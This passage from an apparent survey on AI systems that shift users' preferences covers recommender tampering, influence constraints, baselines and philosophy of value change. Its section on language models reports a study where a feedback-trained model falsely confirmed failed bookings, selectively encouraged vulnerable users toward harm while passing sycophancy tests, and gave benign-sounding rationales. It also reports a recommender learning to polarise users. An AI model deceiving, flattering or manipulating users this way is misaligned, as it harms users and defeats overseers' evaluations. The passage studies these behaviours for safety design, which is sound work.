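Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The larger shifts appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, the results don't show that real services cause them, but they do show that the training method affects how far a system exploits the shifts available to it.

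The horizon in the objective can therefore understate how far ahead a system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose each video to maximise watch time over the whole session. Session length also depends on later recommendations, so this objective is less short-sighted than it looks. If a company repeatedly retrains such a system on its own results, the system's policy should in theory approach that of one that plans ahead.

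*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests for exploitation by comparing a system with one trained the same way in an imagined world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The system "exploits" user tampering if the two would recommend different things in at least one situation. In the reader example, the far-sighted app exploits tampering by this definition, but the short-sighted app does not, because its best article is 0.25 beyond the reader in both worlds.

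In one experiment, a Q-learning system learned to make 30 recommendations to a simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. Showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the system can reach the 75% limit by halfway, it can get about 11 clicks from the last 15 recommendations alone.

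The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the interaction to identify the user's political side. It then showed mainly articles from the opposing side, which the user mostly ignored, and spent the second half on articles from the user's own side. This pattern appeared with both left-wing and right-wing users, and with four types of user that were not in the training data. The system did not use this strategy on the centrist user because it had no way to make that user click more.

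A simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then mostly followed the user's clicks earned similar rewards. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, but training runs repeatedly converged on it. The weak point is the assumption that opposing articles drive people further apart. In the experiments on real people discussed earlier, most moved towards an opposing argument.

### Language models trained on user feedback

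Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

There were four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour in each of them within a few rounds:

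- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.
- When users were unsure about a risky action, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with the user's views, however extreme.

Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

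In another experiment on the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Much of this is not preference change as the control models define it. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so the model got its thumbs-up by pleasing a user who already wanted encouragement. The false bookings worked by giving users a false belief. The advice setting comes closest, because the model's advice changed what users did, which changed their later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, since the simulated users enjoyed the harmful action.

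They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Training on long tasks has become much more common since 2024, so this result is little reassurance about newer models.

The experiment also shows why a system's stated intentions are a poor test. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An auditor looking for a stated plan to exploit users would rarely have found one.

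A deployed product later had a related problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this reward had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Early tests had looked good, but none of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, the effect of the user ratings can't be separated from the rest. The episode also doesn't show whether users' preferences changed.

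### A diagnostic procedure

A designer can first check a diagram for a path from the system's action through the person's evaluations to the reward. The designer can then solve for the best policy, or train one, at several horizons. The table shows the results for the anchored reader and the objective −(u − x)² + 0.5u, with an app that makes a new plan each day.

| Horizon in days | Where the reader settles | Article shown by then | Score per day |
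|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The reader stays at 0 if the system does nothing, so this objective has an influence incentive at every horizon. The movement at a one-day horizon is a side effect, and the rest comes from planning ahead. Lengthening the horizon from one day to 30 almost doubles the movement but raises the daily score by only a third. If the system learns from data, the designer should run this comparison on the whole training process, including any retraining or selection between versions, because these can lengthen the effective horizon.

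The comparison with inaction should follow individual people, because averages can miss those most affected. If a chatbot moves 2% of its users by one standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average shifts by 0.02 SD, which most of the experiments described earlier could not detect. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of missing those users entirely. It is better to sort users by how far they moved and then look for what the most affected have in common.

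The designer should also include people who stopped using the product. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, some of the shift came from changes in who used the service. If moderate readers leave an app, its average reader becomes more extreme even if nobody's views have changed.

All of this depends on the simulator's law of change, which may be wrong about states that are rare in its data, as probably happened in the 2022 recommender study. A system that influences people in a new way is likely to push them into such states, so finding no influence in simulation is weaker evidence than finding some.

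## Limiting how far the system moves people from a baseline

A designer who finds an influence incentive can choose another objective, or keep the objective and limit how far the system may move people. To set a limit, the designer chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between evaluative states, and the maximum distance allowed. Constrained real-time reward is the strictest case, with a maximum of zero.

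### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran call their version "bounded influence". It compares a candidate policy π with a baseline policy π₀ at each step t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

E_π[θₜ] is the person's expected evaluative state at step t under π, and d is whatever distance the designer has chosen. A policy is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

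B is the cumulative budget. Kanwal and Tran include the per-step bound δ_max to limit the speed of change.

An app shows the anchored reader an article at 1 every day. The baseline is to recommend nothing, which leaves the reader at 0, and d is the gap between the reader's position with the app and this baseline. The reader reaches 0.45 by day 10, and the gaps from day 0 to day 10 add up to about 3.2, so the app exceeds a budget of 3. If the sum stopped at day 9, the total would be 2.8 and the app would be within budget.

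The total depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. A lasting change of 0.2 uses up a budget of 3 in 15 days, even if the app does nothing more. A value of B therefore means little without the horizon. A budget that is generous for a month may rule out almost any lasting change over a year.

### Distance is not speed

Kanwal and Tran do not apply the constraint to the reader, but doing so shows that the per-step bound does not limit how fast the reader moves. With δ_max at 0.2, the slow drift towards 0.5 fails on day 3, when the reader reaches 0.24, although they moved only 0.06 that day. If a persuasive chatbot moved the same reader from 0 to 0.2 in one conversation and kept them there, it would pass both tests, because the gap would never exceed 0.2 and the ten-day total would be 2. It would still pass if it swung the reader from 0.2 to −0.2 overnight.

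To limit speed, the designer can bound how much the gap changes from one step to the next. A limit of 0.1 a day allows the slow drift but rules out the sudden jump. But this measure is zero when the app holds the reader at 0.5 with a constant supply of articles at 1, and it also counts the reader's own return to the anchor after the app stops.

Research on side effects offers a better measure. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses how to stop an artificial agent from disrupting its surroundings while it does a task. Its "stepwise inaction" baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. The score is the difference between the actual state and that baseline, which for the reader is 0.1(u − x). An app that always shows articles at 1 scores 0.10 on the first day and 0.05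 a day while it holds the reader at 0.5. The score drops to zero as soon as the app stops.

A limit on these daily pushes cannot replace the limit on distance, because small pushes add up. An app that pushes the unanchored reader by 0.05 a day moves them to 0.5 in ten days.

Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks only when it reaches the end. By then, the vase breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the later outcomes of taking an action and of doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing from then on.

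The viewer with the tipping point shows why this matters for preferences. Compared with no autoplay, autoplay raises the viewer's habit by 0.30 on the first day, but this effect would fade. On the fourth day it raises the habit by only 0.23, to 1.03 instead of 0.80, but this takes the habit past the tipping point at 1, after which it grows to 4 by itself. A daily limit of 0.25 would block the harmless increase on the first day and allow the lasting one on the fourth. Running both cases forward reveals the difference, provided the model includes the tipping point.

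### Influence that cancels out

Both parts of Kanwal and Tran's constraint compare expected states, so opposite effects can cancel. If an app pushes half of its unanchored readers to 1 and the other half to −1, their expected position stays at 0, so Δ is zero at every step and the app satisfies the constraint with any budget. This can happen without anyone planning it, as in Rossi and colleagues' simulation, where the recommender sent identical readers to opposite sides because of a few chance clicks.

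A more sophisticated distance does not help if it still compares averages. For models in which a person's preferences are a probability distribution over choices, Kanwal and Tran suggest Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein distance, which measure how far apart two distributions are. But if half of a group of neutral readers come to choose only left-wing articles and the other half only right-wing ones, the average reader still chooses each equally often, so the distance between the old and new averages is zero.

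The designer should instead measure how far each person moves, then average those distances. On this measure, the polarising app scores 1 instead of 0. Limiting the share of people who move a long way also makes sense, because the average can be low even when some people move far.

Nobody can observe the same person under both policies, so this measure requires a simulator, but a randomised experiment can still give a minimum. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' positions is the smallest average movement that could turn one set of positions into the other, so people must have moved at least that far on average, apart from sampling error. For the polarising app, the minimum is again 1. If an app turned every left-wing reader right-wing and vice versa, in equal numbers, the minimum would be zero even though everyone had moved. Comparing people who started from the same position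 would detect this movement.

### Penalties and path-specific objectives

Instead of a hard limit, the designer can charge the system for influence. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ·d(s, b)

A penalty for moving away from the baseline state b, weighted by λ, is subtracted from the original reward R_spec. Carroll and colleagues built a recommender with this kind of penalty in 2022. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to hard limits because hard limits are inflexible. A ban on irreversible changes, for example, would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much someone wanted the omelette.

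A penalty's flexibility is also a weakness, because the app moves people further when doing so becomes more profitable. If the app that maximises −(u − x)² + 0.5u also subtracts λx² each day and plans far ahead, it holds the anchored reader at 0.5/(1 + λ), which is 0.25 when λ is 1. If angry articles become twice as profitable, so that 0.5u becomes u, the same penalty leaves the reader at 0.5. A cap of 0.2 holds in both cases. A penalty therefore makes sense when the designer can say how much influence a given benefit justifies. If no profit would justify going past a certain point, a cap makes more sense.

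Another approach removes the reward for influencing people without limiting the amount of influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the state "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under a default action. In a causal diagram, this cuts every path from the action to the delicate state. The action still earns reward for its other effects, so an app can benefit from making readers loyal but not from changing their opinions.

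Their simplest example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. An app with this kind of objective would similarly have no incentive to radicalise a reader, but would adapt to one who became radical for other reasons.

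The designer needs an estimate of how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy. If that is impractical, they suggest using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing it at a recorded value.

If the app keeps its original objective but scores future articles against the positions the reader would hold without further articles, it gains nothing by preparing the reader for tomorrow. It picks the best article for today, so the reader drifts to 0.25, as with a one-day horizon. The method removes the drift that comes from planning ahead, but not the drift that is a side effect of showing each day's best article. If the designer instead fixes x at 0 for scoring, the app always shows articles at 0.25 and the reader settles at 0.125.

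The table compares these methods for the anchored reader and an app that plans far ahead. The scores leave out the penalty.

| Method | Where the reader settles | Score per day |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Path-specific, from the current position | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Path-specific, frozen at 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| No influence | 0 | 0 |

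Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. But they add that the content that most interests someone, given their present views, might also radicalise them. An app could then radicalise people just by giving them what interests them.

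Path-specific objectives are also hard to check. Beyond a single step, nobody can estimate these effects from experiments without further assumptions, because no experiment can let articles change a reader's clicks while keeping them from changing the reader's opinions. A limit on distance is easier to test, since an experiment can at least show whether the average movement is too large. There is a good case for using both methods, because the path-specific objective removes the reward for changing people and the distance limit restricts the changes that happen anyway.

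### Choosing what to compare with

All these methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a system. The next table keeps the anchored reader and the daily article at 1 and varies only what would have happened otherwise. The average stances are invented.

| Baseline | Average stance of its articles | Reader on day 10 under it | Gap on day 10 | Total gap, days 0 to 10 | Cap of 0.2, budget of 3 |
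|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app, and no other articles | none | 0 | 0.45 | 3.2 | Fails both |
| Random choice from a slanted catalogue | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.9 | Fails the cap |
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.3 | Passes |
| A human tutor's choices | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.6 | Passes |
| No app, but a similar rival | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

Life without the product appears twice because it depends on what the person would do instead. If the reader would otherwise use a rival app that shows the same articles, the measured influence is zero. This is a reasonable way to judge whether one app makes a difference, but a poor standard for regulating an industry, because every company could pass by showing that its rivals offer the same thing.

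The simplest baseline is the person's starting state, but it can lead a system to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a customer in a sushi restaurant who is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised for every irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish away. An app with this baseline would likewise have to resist changes that came from a reader's friends or the reader's own thinking. Carroll and colleagues warned of the same problem in 2022, when they used initial preferences as one of their standards.

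Comparing with a world in which the system never acted avoids this, but can reward the system for undoing its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Because the vase breaks in the baseline world, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. An AI coach that helped someone stop smoking would have the same incentive. If the person would have kept smoking without the coach, each smoke-free day uses up more of the budget, and a relapse would stop this.

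The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it measures each action once, when it happens. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for this reason. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its actions. If it opens the front door to go shopping, for example, it should close the door behind it, because the wind could knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing the door. They conclude that neither baseline prevents harmful undoing while still encouraging the useful kind.

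Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, which would probably crash if it stopped acting. Silence may similarly harm a user who has come to depend on a companion chatbot. If silence is the baseline, abruptly abandoning the user counts as no influence, while gradually helping them to rely on other people counts as a lot. A planned, gradual withdrawal would be a better baseline, but somebody has to design it.

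### Baselines for a feed

For a feed, designers and researchers often use a simpler feed as the baseline instead of inaction. Carroll and colleagues report that a reverse chronological feed may be the most common choice. Others use random recommendations, another recommender or no platform at all. In the 2022 study, the random feed stood in for an ideal in which users could see all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. It is a rough substitute, because random choices from a slanted catalogue are slanted too. A chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's past influence if the algorithm has already led people to follow certain accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

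In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose an audit based on what each user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and followed accounts. The default baseline is a random selection of posts from that content. They chose a separate baseline for each user partly because US law on free speech and platform liability makes it hard to enforce one standard of acceptable content for everyone.

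The auditor gives the platform's algorithm a set of real or invented user profiles and compares the feed for each with that profile's baseline feed. The platform fails if a statistical test detects a difference between the two feeds for any profile, so opposite slants for different users don't cancel out. The test relies on the assumption that people who see similar information will make similar decisions afterwards, because it doesn't measure the users themselves.

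Suppose the auditor compares only the average stance of the articles in each feed, and the articles' stances have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 articles in each feed and a 5% risk of failing an innocent platform, a platform fails only if the two averages differ by more than 0.31. A platform with a steady lean of 0.2 would pass about three times in four, yet it would eventually move the anchored reader to 0.1. Pooling a month of feeds would almost certainly reveal the lean. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends this kind of audit to violations that develop over time, and estimates how filtering affects users' beliefs over a period that the auditor can adjust.

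Cen and colleagues accept that their audit does not protect users from their own choices. If someone follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, the baseline feed contains conspiracy theories, and a platform that must stay close to it will generally show those theories too. The researchers recommend additional regulations to address outcomes that lawmakers agree are undesirable.

### When the baseline is the problem

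Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for preventing manipulation, but is not enough when a person's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that a system may have to intervene in such cases to preserve the person's agency.

For example, the video viewer's settled habit stays at 4 without intervention, so an app that keeps it there causes no divergence and passes any limit. A coach who helps the viewer stop watching lowers the habit to 3.6 on the first day and 2.6 on the fourth. By then the daily divergences add up to 3.6, which exceeds a budget of 3. The habit takes about two weeks without videos to die out, so this budget rules out the coaching before it can work.

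Starting the baseline earlier helps if the product caused the habit. If the baseline is the viewer's life before autoplay, when the habit was 0, the app causes a divergence of 4 every day, and the coach reduces it. A designer should therefore not reset the baseline with each new version of a product, because each reset treats the previous version's effects as natural. An earlier baseline does not help someone whose addiction began outside the product.

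Limiting how far the system moves people from a baseline does not help when a lifetime of discrimination has shaped their preferences. For example, a woman may have learned from the people around her that senior jobs are not for people like her, and so ask a careers chatbot about junior ones. If the chatbot lists only junior jobs, her ambitions develop just as they would have without it. If it tells her that she is qualified for more, it may raise her ambitions and use up the influence it is allowed. Choosing an earlier baseline would not solve this, because her ambitions have been under this pressure for her whole adult life.

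Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. A good careers adviser would have encouraged the woman, so against that baseline the more encouraging chatbot passes and the one that lists only junior jobs may fail. If the adviser shared the prejudice, both results would be reversed. To choose between the two advisers, the designer has to decide which ambitions the woman ought to have had the chance to form, because measuring distance from a baseline can't show which baseline is right.

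## Judging which changes in a person are acceptable

Suppose two AI tutors each teach a similar student for a school year, and both raise the student's interest in physics from 0.2 to 0.7. The patient tutor sets problems that are slightly too hard for her, explains her mistakes and suggests a physics club. The flattering tutor praises whatever she writes, tells her she has a rare gift and hints that her friends are holding her back. If both changes happen at the same pace, a limit on distance from a baseline will either allow both or rule out both. To distinguish between the tutors, a designer has to look at how each change came about, or at what else it did to the student.

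### Whether the person can steer the change

Ammann (2023), in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, calls a change of values illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct the process and correct its course. Ammann judges only the process, and not whether the new values are better than the old ones, because the person's standard for judging them has changed too.

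Ammann's main examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender shows one jazz video after another, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann considers Elsa's change illegitimate and Daniel's legitimate, because he chose it and could have stopped at any point. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the recommender was used to increase the company's revenue and may have exploited compulsive habits.

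Daniel is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, which means working to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully grasp. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes someone who struggles to stay interested and repeatedly tries to "get it right" without knowing exactly what that would mean. This person is "a cause of herself" because the change is her own work. The patient tutor's student may also be aspiring when she keeps at a problem she doesn't yet enjoy.

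A control model can partly measure a person's ability to correct course. The viewer whose habit has a tipping point could switch the app off at any time, but correcting course becomes much harder once the habit no longer fades by itself.

People sometimes have good reasons to make changes they can't undo, so ease of reversal can't be the whole test. A gambler may ask a bank to block all betting payments for a year so that a later change of mind has no effect. The gambler gives up the ability to reverse the decision, but does so knowingly and while still in control. A workable version of Ammann's test would have to allow for such commitments without treating every box a user once ticked as one of them.

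Ammann also objects to preventing legitimate change. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they need room to revise their values, and anyone who wants this freedom for themselves has reason to protect it for others. She worries about what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which people express a value as a metric and then stop noticing what the metric leaves out. A tutor that optimises exam grades could do this to a student who might otherwise have discovered that she liked building things. Her preferences would not have changed, so a limit on influence would not prevent the loss.

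According to Ammann, systems that predict behaviour for profit also tend to make people's values simpler and more predictable. In a comment on her essay, one of the researchers behind the natural-shifts objective disagrees. He writes that most current recommenders look only one step ahead, and that clickbait may get a click now while making the user less predictable later. He adds that even a completely benevolent company would face the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

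### What people want to want

A designer could ask the student what kind of person she would like to become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference she might express. Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes to be rid of them. Preference-change preferences are about how those preferences are changed, so the student may be happy to end up loving physics but object to being flattered into it.

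Preferences about method matter because people can like a change in themselves but object to how it was brought about. Franklin and colleagues point to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. They also cite a proposal for "sludge audits", which look for features that make it needlessly hard for people to do what is good for them. A tutoring company could ask students at the start whether they accept methods such as reminders, competition with classmates or unearned praise, and use only the ones they accept.

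Some philosophers and economists would rather consult an idealised version of the student, who is fully informed and has had time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that this choice already depends on a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and they may not want calm reflection to decide. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a passing wish to be more studious would not justify taking away a student's football.

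Meta-preferences can be products of pressure. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong meta-preference not to have such disobedient desires. An assistant that served her meta-preferences would help her suppress the one desire that seems to be her own.

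Friedman's case resembles what Jon Elster called adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour, without noticing that its preference has adapted to what is available. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their circumstances. He thought only adaptation undermined autonomy, but according to Colburn he never found a satisfactory way to tell the two apart. The fact that adaptation is unconscious isn't enough to distinguish it, because hunger and tiredness also produce desires without any conscious decision.

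Colburn's solution is to ask whether the influence is covert. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while the person is unaware of that explanation. The fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes taste bad if it knew that it disliked them because they were out of reach. Similarly, cinema-goers who want ice cream because of single-frame adverts can't sincerely give the adverts as their reason. By contrast, someone who takes up a cheap hobby because sailing costs too much can state the whole explanation and still want the hobby.

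This test separates the two tutors fairly well. The patient tutor could explain its entire method to the student without weakening it, whereas the other tutor would spoil its praise by saying "I praise you whatever you write, because praise keeps you here." A company could run a version of this test by telling a random half of its users how the product influences them and checking whether the effect survives. The result would need careful interpretation, because people who learn about a hidden influence sometimes keep the desire and find new reasons for it. Colburn also presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient, and threats, for example, work without being hidden.

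The test also helps with the woman in the previous section who asks a careers chatbot only about junior jobs. If she says that senior work wouldn't suit her, but the real explanation is that nobody like her ever got such work, her preference is adaptive. That is a reason for the chatbot to mention senior jobs, and no measure of distance could provide it. The chatbot still has to find out whether this is the real explanation, because some people do prefer junior jobs.

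### Four constraints on a tutor

Kanwal and Tran take the term "meta-preferences" from Franklin and colleagues but use it for constraints on which policies a system may follow. The designer therefore writes down the meta-preferences, and nobody has to ask the student for hers. Kanwal and Tran say their set is not uniquely correct. It contains bounded influence and four other constraints.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's layers of preference:

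D_coh(θ₀, s₀) + γD_coh(θ₁, s₁) + γ²D_coh(θ₂, s₂) + … ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how much the layers disagree about what to do in situation s, which consists of the world state and the person's beliefs. The discount γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight. ε_coh is the most conflict the designer will tolerate.

Suppose D_coh is the share of pairs of evening activities that the student's wants and goals rank in opposite orders. At first both rank videos above football and football above physics, so D_coh is 0. The patient tutor then interests her in becoming an engineer, which reverses the ranking by her goals. D_coh stays at 1 for the ten weeks her wants take to match her new goals. Summed weekly without discounting, the total is 10. A tutor that talked her out of engineering on the first evening would have a total of 0.

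The constraint therefore counts against aspiration, since an aspirant wants to be further along than she is. Discounting doesn't help much. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per week, the total penalty is 6.5 for ten weeks of conflict and 10 for a lifetime, so resolving the conflict after ten weeks reduces the penalty by only about a third.

Adaptive preferences can easily pass a coherence test, because a person who gives up an ambition no longer feels torn. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that sour grapes, unlike character planning, leaves a person without a coherent preference structure. The fox in the fable lowers its opinion of the grapes it can't reach without reconsidering what makes grapes good. D_coh would detect this mismatch only if the designer compared the fox's view of particular grapes with its general tastes. Comparing its wants with its goals would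 not reveal the mismatch.

The formula also has no baseline. Kanwal and Tran describe ε_coh as the amount of conflict the system is allowed to induce, but the sum includes conflict the person already had. Someone who comes to a therapy chatbot because they are torn between two ways of living could exceed the limit before the first session has had any effect. Subtracting the conflict expected without the chatbot would fix this.

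**Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, looking back from their final preference state θ_T, not be too dissatisfied with the trajectory τ:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Kanwal and Tran define D_refl to be high when the person would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. Suppose the patient tutor's student rates her year at 6 out of 10 and thinks a lighter timetable would have made it an 8, so her dissatisfaction is 2. The flattering tutor's student rates her year at 10 and can't imagine a better one, so her dissatisfaction is 0. If the designer sets the limit at 1, only the flattering tutor passes. Like final reward, this constraint relies on an endorsement produced by the influence being judged, and a stricter limit makes this problem worse.

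Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. Asking the student again some months after the tutoring ends would be better still, since the effect of the flattery may have faded by then. But if the flattery has changed her permanently, she will still approve of the change.

Even without manipulation, a person's endorsement of a change can fail to settle whether the change is acceptable. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns events, such as becoming a parent, that teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change their core preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein consider the common legal and policy test of whether an intervention makes people better off in their own judgment. They argue that the test may give no unique answer for such experiences, because people might be happy with their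 choice either way. If the student would be equally glad to have become a physicist or a nurse, a tutor that can steer her towards either career satisfies the constraint whichever it picks.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Callard's objection that this gives no way to value one discovery over another, which the student would need to choose between physics and nursing. It also describes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's more practical proposal to take big decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A tutor could suggest a week at a summer school before a degree. But small steps can lead somewhere nobody chose, as they did for Pollak's smoker, so the student would need to stop occasionally and consider the whole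 path.

**Epistemic integrity** covers factual beliefs that influence preferences. For every such belief b, the expected error after the next step must be no larger than the error now:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

This applies to factual mistakes, not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. The flattering tutor fails if it convinces the student that she has a talent she lacks.

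The patient tutor also fails. Physics teachers often begin by describing electrons as circling the nucleus like planets, which is wrong but helps students get started. Suppose a student first gives this picture a 50% chance of being accurate. If we measure error as the square of the probability she gives to the false claim, hers is 0.25. After the first lesson she is 90% sure, and her error rises to 0.81. A year later the tutor explains why the picture is wrong, and her probability drops to 5% and her error to 0.0025. If the picture also made her want to study chemistry, the constraint applies to this belief and forbids the first lesson, however much she would have learned by the end.

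The designer could instead compare the student's error at the start and end of a course, and limit how long she may be left with any false picture. Telling her that the picture is a simplification would also help, because she could then use it without believing it. But these repairs require a planned end to the course. A chatbot that people use indefinitely has no such end, so it could keep postponing the correction.

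The constraint can also be too weak. A tutor might tell a student only true stories, all about physicists with wonderful careers, until she badly overestimates her chances of such a career. This violates the constraint, but the designer will notice only if the tracked beliefs include the student's estimate of those chances.

**Empowerment under uncertainty** requires a system to favour actions that keep a person's options open when their preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable. Kanwal and Tran's paper gives it no formula of its own. Researchers often measure empowerment by the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next, which shows how far the person's choices determine the outcome. If the student can reliably get into any of four degree courses by choosing it, she has 2 bits of empowerment. If the tutor persuades her to drop subjects until only two courses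 remain, she has 1 bit. If a lottery assigns the places, she has none, even though all four courses are still possible.

This gives sensible advice about a 14-year-old who is good at everything. It is less useful for someone who wants to become a concert violinist, which means giving up many other possibilities early. The bits also don't measure how good the options are, so four dull courses count for more than two excellent ones. Kanwal and Tran add that a system should preserve a person's capacity to form new beliefs and preferences as well as their outward options. That capacity would be much harder to measure.

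The requirement also has a loophole, because it weakens as the system becomes more confident. Suppose the flattering tutor has narrowed the student's interests until she asks only for physics and more praise. Her preferences are now consistent and easy to predict, so the tutor has little uncertainty about them and the requirement does less to protect her other options. A designer could close this loophole by basing the requirement on how uncertain the system was before it began to influence her.

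Combining the constraints works better than using any one alone. The flattering tutor passes reflective endorsement but fails epistemic integrity, and would probably fail empowerment if the designer closed the loophole. The patient tutor passes all four only if the tolerances are loose enough to allow ten weeks of conflict, some regret and a temporary mistake about electrons. Kanwal and Tran don't specify these tolerances, so a designer has to choose them with cases like these in mind.

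### Whether preferences are the right target

The four constraints still treat alignment as a matter of managing preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll (who also worked on the DR-MDP) and colleagues doubt that preferences are an adequate basis for alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone rather than its foundation.

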